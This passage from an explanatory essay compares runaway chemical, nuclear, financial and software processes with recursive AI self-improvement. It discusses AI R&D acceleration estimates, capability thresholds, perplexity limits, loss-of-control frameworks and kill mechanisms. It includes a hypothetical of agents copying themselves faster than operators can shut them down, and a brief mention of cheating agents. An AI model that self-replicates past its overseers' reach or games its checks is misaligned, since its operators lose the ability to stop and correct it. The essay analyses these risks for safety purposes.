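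*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and disputes the word "unquestionably". Good's argument shows that the feedback is positive, but not that it is strong enough to cause a runaway. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, research can slow down even as the researchers get better. Improvements have become harder to find in fields from farming to computer chips, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

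Their model starts with the efficiency of AI algorithms, *A*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in *A* makes further improvements arrive *E* per cent faster, with the number of staff and the amount of computing held fixed. Then

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*E* − 1)

If *E* is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time *A* quadruples, so growth slows down. If *E* is 1.5, the growth rate doubles each time *A* quadruples, so growth keeps speeding up. If *E* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The threshold is 1, as it is for *k*, but when *k* is below 1 the reactor's chain reaction dies out, whereas AI with *E* below 1 still improves, at a slowing rate unless somebody adds people or computers. LeCun expects gradual progress, which fits a value below 1, while what Yudkowsky and Soares expect fits a value above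 1.

To estimate *E*, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the effects along the loop, from better algorithms to better models and from better models to faster research, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate the real figure at about 9 per cent, based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers. On that estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain its own acceleration, though they think it has been getting stronger.

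AI companies use AI for more of their research than they used to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that its model Claude led 26 per cent of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it fully on its own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the estimate rests on about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records, and that Claude rated how far AI had automated them. An outside rating would be more convincing, but it would still measure who leads the work rather than how much faster the work goes.

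Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

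This is good evidence that the feedback is real, but it doesn't show that *E* is above 1. *E* describes what happens when staff and computing stay fixed, and Anthropic's did not. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. But companies also use computing for experiments and for running the AI that helps with research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

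### What could hold the research loop back

Time is the hardest limit to remove. Suppose one round of research takes a week of thinking and coding and three weeks of running experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the round shrinks from 4 weeks to 3.1, and research goes only about 1.3 times as fast. Experiments then set the pace, much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor, as long as the loop can't sustain itself without them. If AI could make enough progress between experiments to sustain the loop, they would no longer limit its speed. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists or where it would be.

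A shortage of computing power would also slow research, because companies need computing power both to run experiments and to train new models. Money limits the process less than it seems to, because better AI can earn more and its makers can spend the earnings on more computers, which may ease the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in their model, but note that power supplies, capital and the growth of the wider economy could still restrict it.

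AI can also loosen the limit on experiments by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

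That looks like a process speeding up, but another measure from the same tests shows steady growth. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured only the quality of the models' final results, and not how much computing they had used, they found a doubling every 14.6 months. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for ideas that were not in the published research, and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the lack of new ideas may be due more to the tasks than to the models. Real research seldom comes with a clear score, and when the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

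Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into the model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, the loop would sustain itself for most plausible values of the main unknown, which is how much progress speeds up when researchers get better. If a third of the spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only for the upper half of those values, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. By this calculation, human researchers are part of the damping, which companies are removing as they automate the work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

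Governments and companies could add damping by agreeing to slow down. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said the world should have the option to slow or pause developing the most advanced AI. Such an agreement would be more like an emergency rod than hot metal, because somebody would have to decide to use it and the others would have to comply.

Nobody has yet measured a self-sustaining loop in AI research. The best published estimate is below the threshold, but it is based on limited data. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could also make small, deliberate changes, as the engineers at EBR-II did. For example, they could give some research teams last year's model for a month and compare their progress with that of teams using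 the new one.

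## Can the point of no return be seen and kept at a distance?

People can safely run a process that speeds itself up if they know where its point of no return is and stay well short of it. Chemical engineers do this every day with reactions that give off heat, and they have had a theory for finding that point since the late 1920s. Some still lose control of their plants, often because they never measured how close to it they were working.

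### Where heating outruns cooling

Nearly all chemical reactions go faster when they are hotter. A reaction that gives off heat therefore speeds itself up, and it runs away unless the heat escapes fast enough. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out the limit in 1927 and 1928. In *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, Semenov (1942) credited the idea to the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff, who had described it in words in the 1880s. Semenov had reached it separately, by way of electrical insulators. A warm insulator carries more current, which warms it further until it melts.

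Suppose the contents of a vessel are at temperature *T* and the coolant around it is at *T*₀. Then

heat produced = *A* e^(−*E*/*RT*)

heat removed = *K*(*T* − *T*₀)

*E* is the activation energy, which sets how sharply the reaction responds to temperature, and *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. *A* depends on how much material is reacting and how much heat it releases, and *K* depends mainly on the cooling surface. Temperatures are in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero.

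Plotted against temperature, heat production is a curve that bends upwards and heat removal is a straight line. If the cooling is strong, they cross twice. The vessel settles at the lower crossing, because if it gets slightly warmer it loses more heat than it makes. The upper crossing is the point of no return. Just below it the vessel cools back down, and just above it the reaction makes heat faster than the walls can remove it. If the cooling weakens or the coolant warms up, the two crossings move towards each other until the line only touches the curve. Beyond that, the vessel can't settle at any temperature.

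Where they touch, the line and the curve have the same height and the same slope. Those two conditions together give, to a good approximation,

*T* − *T*₀ = *RT*₀²/*E*

For a reaction with *E* = 100,000 joules per mole and coolant at 400 K (127°C), a vessel at its limit is only about 13 K hotter than its coolant (8.314 × 400² / 100,000). That difference would not look alarming on a thermometer. Semenov's examples gave similar figures, such as 16 degrees for a gas at 700 K.

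If the same reaction produces heat at half the limiting rate, the vessel settles about 3 degrees above the coolant and would have to reach about 40 degrees above it to run away. But coolant that arrives 10 degrees warmer than usual would remove the factor-of-two margin in heat output, which doubles with roughly 10 degrees of warming.

Chemists can check the theory's predictions. Semenov's colleague David Frank-Kamenetskii used measurements of the slow decomposition of methyl nitrate vapour to calculate the temperature at which the vapour should ignite by itself. He calculated 590 K at one pressure, where the experiment gave 597 K, and 566 K at another, where it gave 546 K.

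Engineers now use two numbers based on this theory. In *Determination of the Self-Accelerating Decomposition Temperature (S.A.D.T.) from Thermal Stability Data*, Mores, Nolan and O'Brien define the *temperature of no return* as the temperature where the line touches the curve, above which the equipment can't carry away all the heat. The *time to maximum rate* is how long the reaction would take to reach its fastest rate if no heat escaped. It is roughly *RT*²/*E* divided by the rate at which the material is warming itself. In the example above, this time is about 11 hours for material warming itself by 0.02 degrees a minute, and 13 minutes at 1 degree a minute.

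The boundary between mild and explosive behaviour is less sharp than it appears on the graph, because a reaction uses up its ingredients. *Thermal Explosions with Extensive Reactant Consumption* explains that when a model accounts for this, every reaction reaches some maximum temperature and the exact boundary disappears. That maximum can still be high enough to burst the vessel.

### Why a larger vessel has less margin

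The theory also explains why the point of no return can't be looked up in a table of chemical properties. The temperature at which a gas ignites depends on how easily heat escapes from its container. Semenov remarked that people had treated this temperature as a constant of the substance for forty years, although van 't Hoff's analysis had already shown that it was not.

A vessel ten times as wide, deep and tall as another holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface. A reaction that ran at half the limiting rate in the small vessel would run at five times the limiting rate in the large one, with the same ingredients at the same temperature.

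Etchells, in *Why Reactions Run Away*, gives figures from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Ordinary laboratory glassware loses 3 to 6 watts per kilogram for each degree of temperature difference, while a 2,500-litre reactor typically loses about 0.5. A reaction that needs heating in a flask may therefore need a lot of cooling in a plant. Before one explosion, published laboratory tests had shown a material beginning to decompose at between 270 and 299°C. Investigators later found that it would decompose at 153°C in a vessel the size of the plant's.

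The highest safe surrounding temperature also depends on the container's shape. Mores and colleagues calculated this limit for 220 litres of an organic peroxide, a compound that releases heat as it breaks down. It ranged from 103°C for a flat slab to 61°C for a cylinder, though part of the difference came from using two different models. For a large enough container, they found no safe surrounding temperature, because heat from the middle could not get out in time. Semenov's simpler model, which assumes that the whole vessel is at one temperature, does not predict this.

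### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive called MCMT. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had never worked with reactive chemical processes before. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the chemist made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor between 2000 and 2001, working from old patents. The batches sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling. T2 then bought a second-hand reactor that held 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). If the two vessels had the same shape, the new one had about a twentieth as much cooling surface per litre.

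The first full-size batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly. The fifth ran away, and the tenth also overheated. T2 changed the recipe between batches instead of repeating a recipe to find the cause. After the eleventh batch, the chemical engineer told investors that production had started successfully. T2 increased the batch size by a third starting with the 42nd batch, in July 2005, and investigators found no record of any analysis of how this would affect the process.

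In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. The operators heated the mixture until the reaction could warm itself, turned off the heating at about 149°C and started cooling at about 182°C. They cooled the reactor by letting city water into a jacket around it, where the water boiled off. T2 had only one water connection to the jacket and no backup that the operator could use immediately. It did no preventive maintenance on the cooling system and ran the parts until they failed. Earlier operating procedures included instructions for a cooling failure, but the ones in use in 2007 did not.

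On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the temperature rose past the point where cooling should have held it. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem. They came back, and the chemical engineer went to look at the reactor. He told an employee that he thought there would be a fire, waved people away and returned to the control room. At 1:33 the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the chemical engineer and three employees and injured another 32 people, 28 of them working at nearby businesses.

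Nobody knows which part of the cooling system failed. The investigators concluded that cooling was the problem because they had ruled out other causes, such as contamination or the wrong ingredients, and because survivors remembered the operator reporting a cooling problem. They then tested the recipe in small sealed cells and found two reactions. The first, at about 177°C, was the one T2 wanted. The second began above 199°C, when the sodium reacted with the solvent and the temperature rose at 1,300 degrees a minute until the cells burst.

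The chemist's laboratory tests had never gone above 193°C, 6 degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. In the plant, operators routinely let the mixture get within 17 degrees of that temperature before they started cooling it.

The reactor had a rupture disk that would burst under excess pressure and let gas out through a 4-inch pipe. T2 had sized this vent for the hydrogen that a normal batch gives off, and the disk was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. The investigators thought that a vent of any size with that setting would probably have been too late once the second reaction had begun. If the same disk had been set to 75 pounds per square inch, it would probably have burst during the first reaction. The boiling liquid would then have carried away heat and ingredients, and the second reaction would not have started.

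### What 174 batches could show

T2 had made 174 batches without an explosion. The rule of three, applied earlier to the X-29's flights, gives 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of an explosion was below about 1 in 58 per batch. T2 was making three batches a week by then, so a risk of 1 in 58 would mean an explosion about every 19 weeks.

Even that calculation is too favorable to T2, because it treats all the batches as alike when the company had changed the recipe and the batch size. A successful batch showed that the cooling had worked that day, but not how close the mixture had come to the second reaction or how long the operators would have had if the water had stopped. The three early batches that overheated were better evidence of the margin than all the later successes, because they showed how easily the reaction could produce heat faster than the cooling removed it. T2 dealt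 with each one by adjusting the recipe or the controls. Its employees came to expect that the chemical engineer could handle such problems, which is why they called him back that afternoon.

Larger companies make the same mistake. In 2012 a tank of acrylic acid exploded at a Nippon Shokubai plant in Himeji, Japan, killing one firefighter and injuring 36 other people. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) reports that workers had filled the 70,000-litre tank for a test, though it usually held much less. They had not switched on the circulation that would have kept hot acid from sitting still in the upper part of the tank. The tank had too few thermometers to show that the acid was heating itself. Workers had dealt with earlier incidents of this kind by spraying water, so they believed it would work again.

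### Finding the edge with a few millilitres

T2 could have found the second reaction before building its plant. The standard tool is a calorimeter, an instrument that measures the heat a reaction gives off. Mores and colleagues used an accelerating rate calorimeter, which holds up to 8 millilitres of material in a strong metal cell. It works in steps:

1. The instrument warms the sample by a few degrees.
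2. It waits for the temperature to settle.
3. It looks for self-heating, and can detect as little as 0.02 degrees a minute.
4. If it finds none, it warms the sample again. If it finds some, it keeps the surroundings as hot as the sample, so that almost no heat escapes, and records the temperature and pressure as the reaction runs its course.

Little heat escapes from the instrument, so a few millilitres in it behave more like the middle of a large vessel than like a flask on a bench. The engineers deliberately take a sample too small to hurt anyone past the point of no return. They can then use the theory to calculate the temperature of no return for a vessel of any size, including one in the plant.

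Battery researchers look for the point of no return in a similar way. Tam, Fang and Chen heated lithium-ion cells and cut off the heat at different times after the cell's safety valve gave way. With one common type of cell at a quarter of full charge, they had about 90 seconds to cut off the heat and prevent ignition. At half charge, they had about 40 seconds. At three-quarters charge or more, the cell ignited even if they stopped heating it within 10 seconds. A battery designer can use these times to decide whether an alarm would help.

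Engineers use the same measurements to choose vents. Etchells describes a reactor that exploded with a 2-inch vent. It would have needed an 8-inch vent, which has 16 times the area. At another plant, the company had gradually raised the pressure at which a rupture disk would burst. By the time the disk burst, the contents were hotter and were producing gas faster than the vent could release it.

All this suggests that optimists such as LeCun are right about chemistry, at least in principle. The point of no return exists, instruments can find it, and T2's explosion was preventable. But companies don't always use the available methods. When the Health and Safety Executive surveyed 94 reaction vessels at 82 British factories, fewer than half the companies had clearly done any assessment of reaction hazards. Some had sized their vents by "professional judgement", without calculation. One of T2's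 consultants had recommended a formal study of what could go wrong, but investigators found no evidence that T2 ever did it.

### Trevor Kletz and inherent safety

Besides measuring the margin, engineers can change the process so that it needs a smaller one. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued for this in a 1978 article, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. Four years earlier, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people after a large amount of hot cyclohexane escaped. Kletz thought companies spent too much effort guarding large stocks of dangerous material and too little asking whether they needed them. He recommended keeping less of the material, replacing it with something safer, using it under milder conditions and making plants simple enough that mistakes are hard to make.

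At T2, a solvent that did not react with sodium would have removed the second reaction, if the chemist could have found a suitable one. Engineers can also feed an ingredient in slowly so that it reacts as it arrives. If the cooling then fails, they stop the feed, and only the small amount already inside can react. This limits the heat because, according to the European Commission's explanation of runaway reactions, the temperature rise after a cooling failure is proportional to the amount of unreacted material in the vessel. T2 loaded everything at the start, so the reactor already held enough energy to destroy itself when the operator turned on the heat.

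If the vessel is too cold during slow feeding, the ingredient builds up unreacted, and the plant faces the same risk of a runaway as T2 did. Operators still have to check that the reaction is keeping up with the feed, though that is easier than controlling a full load.

### Thresholds for AI models

To keep a safe distance from the point of no return, engineers need a quantity they can measure, and they need to know the value at which they lose control. In a nuclear reactor these are the multiplication factor and prompt criticality. At T2 they would have been the temperature of the mixture and 199°C. AI companies have proposed several quantities to measure, but so far none has a known value at which control is lost.

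Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that include *capability thresholds*. These are levels of ability, for example at hacking or AI research, at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, note that some companies have also promised to assess abilities that could help a model "undermine human control". Companies assess a model's abilities using its results on a set of tests and the judgement of the staff who run them. Each company sets its thresholds where it thinks more protection will be needed. That may be sensible, but nobody found these thresholds by taking a system past the point of no return, as the investigators did with T2's recipe.

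It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, for instance, could say only that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Developers would want better tests in that situation, just as a chemist would want a better thermometer if the current one could show only that a vessel might be above 199°C.

A threshold on a model's abilities also leaves out the model's surroundings, which affect how much damage it could do. A model that is good at hacking is less dangerous on an isolated computer than with an internet connection, a payment account and permission to start copies of itself. Such a threshold treats the point of no return as a property of the model, much as people once treated the ignition temperature as a property of the gas.

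### Limiting AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies across the industry agree on limits using a single measurement called *perplexity*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as people gain confidence in safety methods and become more capable themselves. Altman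 and Brockman argued that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

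Suppose the probabilities for three pieces were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has advantages as a measurement. It is a single number, and an outside tester could calculate it on text the company has never seen. Developers can also forecast it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, showed that the logarithm of perplexity falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. A company can therefore train small models and predict the perplexity of a much larger one fairly well. This is the nearest thing AI has to the chemist's rule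 for scaling up a result from a test cell to a plant.

But the rule only forecasts how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows which perplexity corresponds to a loss of control. Human performance doesn't provide a natural threshold either, since Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, found that even quite small models of the time beat people at this task. A model can be far better than us at guessing the next word and still be much worse at running a company. If the limit is meant to restrict how far AI may surpass people, somebody will have to work out how perplexity relates to the abilities that matter.

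Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make it a much better agent without making it any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its agents while its perplexity stayed the same.

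Etchells describes a similar problem at a chemical plant. After a resin reactor exploded, investigators found that the thermometer used to control it was above the surface of the liquid. The thermometer may have been accurate, but it was not measuring the liquid's temperature.

Kaplan's objections make perplexity a poor choice as the only limit, since companies would have a strong incentive to improve whatever it doesn't measure. It could still be one measurement among several, and a sudden drop would be a good reason to look more closely at a model.

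### Waiting between steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a company with a much stronger model should leave a margin of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also called for outside testing and for giving the government power to block risky training.

This is similar to how the calorimeter goes up a step, waits and checks for trouble before going further. It also weakens the feedback directly, because a model can't speed up research it isn't yet allowed to do. The wait would not require anyone to know exactly where the point of no return is.

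Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on how fast the process is going and how long testers need to find a problem. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments had been doubling about every three months, so a 90-day wait would last about one doubling. We know much less about how long testers need. The calorimeter's wait is useful because the instrument measures against a definite threshold, 0.02 degrees of self-heating a minute. Testers of AI models would need something equally definite, such as a set rise in the speed of research when the new model joins a small team. Without that, the 90 days could pass without anyone learning whether it was safe to go on, and the company would have good commercial reasons to treat the lack of bad news as permission.

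### The *Loss of Control Playbook*

Stix and colleagues take a different approach in their *Loss of Control Playbook*. They concentrate on what surrounds the model, because they think researchers understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control. They divide these surroundings into the model's deployment context (what people use it for and where), its affordances (the tools and resources within its reach) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). An agent that sorts invoices might have a payment system among its affordances but permission only to read from it.

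Their main advice is to give each system only the permissions its task requires. They also want companies to consider everything a tool would let the system do before connecting it, and to examine how a failure could spread to other systems. Limiting permissions is like Kletz's approach of keeping a smaller amount of dangerous material in the vessel. Both have the advantage that a company can use them without first finding the point of no return. Some researchers want to go further and build AI that pursues no goals of its own.

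The *Playbook* also sorts failures by severity and how hard they are to interrupt. A *deviation* does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent, in the extreme case because everyone is dead. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity and persistence, using economic damage as a stand-in for severity. Both scales are arbitrary, and Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are not exact. They give no capability thresholds or risk estimates. The graph can help a government decide what to prepare for, but it can't show how close today's systems are to any boundary.

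They also don't expect tight permissions to last. They predict that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems more tools, more authority and more important jobs, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". An AI system would then have enough access, or could get it, for either bad goals or a simple malfunction to cause a loss of control. T2's reactor was in much the same state each time workers had loaded it, and stayed intact only while the cooling worked.

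Chemical companies have a procedure for this kind of gradual change, called management of change. Before anyone increases a batch, swaps an ingredient or removes an instrument, someone has to work out how the change affects the hazard. In the 90 runaway accidents the European Commission studied, at least seven companies had no such procedure. An AI company could apply the same rule to permissions. Before it lets an agent that reads invoices also make payments, or lets an agent run for a week instead of an hour, it should analyse the agent again, however well the agent has behaved so far.

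### What a calorimeter for AI would need

Capability thresholds and perplexity describe the model, while the *Playbook* covers its surroundings. In chemistry, the point of no return depends on both the reaction and its vessel, and a calorimeter lets engineers combine the two. They measure how fast the reaction heats itself in a small sample, then calculate what a particular vessel can withstand.

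Nothing in AI does this yet, but researchers could build something like it for a few simple quantities. For example, they could let agents start copies of themselves on a closed network, measure how fast the number of copies grows, and see how many the operators can still shut down. Vaid's networks of cheating agents were an experiment of this kind.

The result is hard to carry over to a larger system. Vaid had no formula for predicting which programming problems would lead to cheating. Engineers who double the width of a vessel know that each litre will have half the cooling surface, but nobody knows what happens to the growth rate when a company doubles the number of its agents or the length of their tasks. To find out, researchers would have to run the same experiment at several sizes and check whether the smaller ones predict the larger. If they don't, a good result at one size is about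 as poor a guide to a larger system as T2's 110 batches in a one-litre reactor were.

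## Does the stop work, and in time?

Nobody can yet calculate how close an AI agent is to the point of no return, so it is important to be able to stop one. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would let a government order an AI system to shut down, and researchers suggested building a stop into the chips it runs on. Stock traders, programmers and nuclear engineers have relied on stops that came too late, were too weak or ended only part of the process.

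### What a stop has to do

A kill mechanism has to meet five conditions:

1. It acts on whatever is sustaining the process.
2. It is independent of the process, so that the process can't disable or block it.
3. It fails safe, so that losing power or a signal does not leave the process running.
4. It has enough control authority to end the process at whatever size it has reached.
5. Someone, or some device, can detect the problem, decide to stop and carry out the stop before the process passes the point of no return.

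The fuel valves in the Australian mines failed the first condition, since the engines were running on methane. The last condition is a sum. If a process starts at size *x*₀ and grows at rate *p*, the time it takes to reach the point of no return, *x*ᵣ, is

*t* = (1/*p*) ln(*x*ᵣ/*x*₀)

In the invented example from earlier, agents start copies of themselves and the operators can shut down 1,000 a minute. If the number of agents doubles every 10 minutes, the point of no return is about 14,400 agents, and a group of 10 reaches it in 105 minutes. Staff who need 60 minutes to notice, 30 to agree on a shutdown and 5 to start it would act after 95 minutes, just in time. If the number doubles every 5 minutes, the point of no return falls to about 7,200 agents and the group reaches it in 47 minutes, so the same staff would be far too late.

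| | Doubling every 10 minutes | Doubling every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the point of no return | 105 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Time the staff need | 95 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Time with an automatic limit of 100 agents, plus 5 minutes to start the shutdown | 38 minutes | 22 minutes |

The automatic limit works at both speeds because a faster process reaches it sooner, whereas the staff take an hour to notice either way. But a customer with a good reason to run 100 agents would also trigger the limit, causing a false alarm.

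### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program ran on eight servers, and each still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had not used since 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterwards.

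Knight then wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened that morning, orders with the marker reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders for shares that customers had already received.

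According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s 2013 order against Knight, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

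Knight had information about the error and a position limit, but no automatic stop. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, which no software enforced. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have exceeded the limit in about a second.

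Knight also had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had the old function, so marked orders now triggered it there too. As with the emergency rods at Chernobyl, the attempt to stop the process made it worse. Disconnecting all eight servers from the exchanges would have been cruder, but the technicians could have done it without understanding the fault.

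Knight's losses came to roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. They did not grow exponentially, and Knight would have had much less time to respond if each wrong order had led to several more.

LeCun could fairly call this preventable. The SEC had adopted a rule in 2010 that required brokers to have automatic controls on their exposure, but it learned that Knight had no such stop only after the firm had lost the money. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under that rule, with a $12 million penalty.

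### A five-second pause

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is better evidence for automatic stops. That afternoon a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set it to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This created positive feedback, because the reselling raised the trading volume and the program sold faster in response.

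In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume looked healthy even though there were almost no real buyers. At 2:45:28 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange calculated that the next trades could set off a cascade of automatic sales and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

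The fund's program had sold a little under half its contracts by then and sold the rest as the price climbed, so the pause can't have worked by removing the seller. It probably interrupted the rapid trading between the other traders and gave buyers time to return. Buyers might have returned anyway, and we can't rule that out from a single event, but staff of the SEC and the futures regulator found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds.

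The exchange had decided in advance when to pause trading, so nobody needed to recognise a crash and argue about it. It also controlled the only market for that contract, so traders could not avoid the pause by going elsewhere. But it had no authority over other markets. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered, and some traded for a penny over the next quarter of an hour. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments before. Within weeks the SEC approved similar pauses for individual shares.

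### The Morris worm's weak limit

A limit can act on the right thing and still be too weak. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Morris wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so he had to keep copies from piling up on the same machine. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, normally did not add another lasting copy.

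An administrator could have used that check as a defence by making a clean computer report that it was already infected. To get around this, Morris had the worm ignore the check one time in seven.

That ratio sets a multiplication factor like the one in a reactor. If each copy tries *m* computers that are already infected, it adds about *m*/7 extra copies. The extra copies die out if each makes fewer than seven attempts, but at 70 attempts each copy leads to 10 more. Morris had expected few repeat attempts and counted on administrators to restart their machines every week or two, which would remove the worm from memory. But copies accumulated within hours, and computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet, though nobody counted them.

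Morris and a friend at Harvard then sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and keep it from returning. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help, according to the US appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991. The message had to travel over the network that the worm was flooding, so the stop was not independent of the process. Many administrators disconnected their computers, which worked, but then they couldn't receive the repairs that other programmers were sending by email.

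### Fukushima's remaining heat

On 11 March 2011, a powerful earthquake struck off the east coast of Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed, but all three cores melted over the next few days.

A scram ends fission, but the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat. This *decay heat* is about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and half a per cent after a day. Unit 1, the smallest of the three, could produce 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. An hour after the scram it was producing about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 20 tonnes of water an hour. Decay heat falls slowly after that, and ten hours after a shutdown it is still more than half what it was after one hour.

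The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and diesel generators took over powering the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, along with batteries and switchgear.

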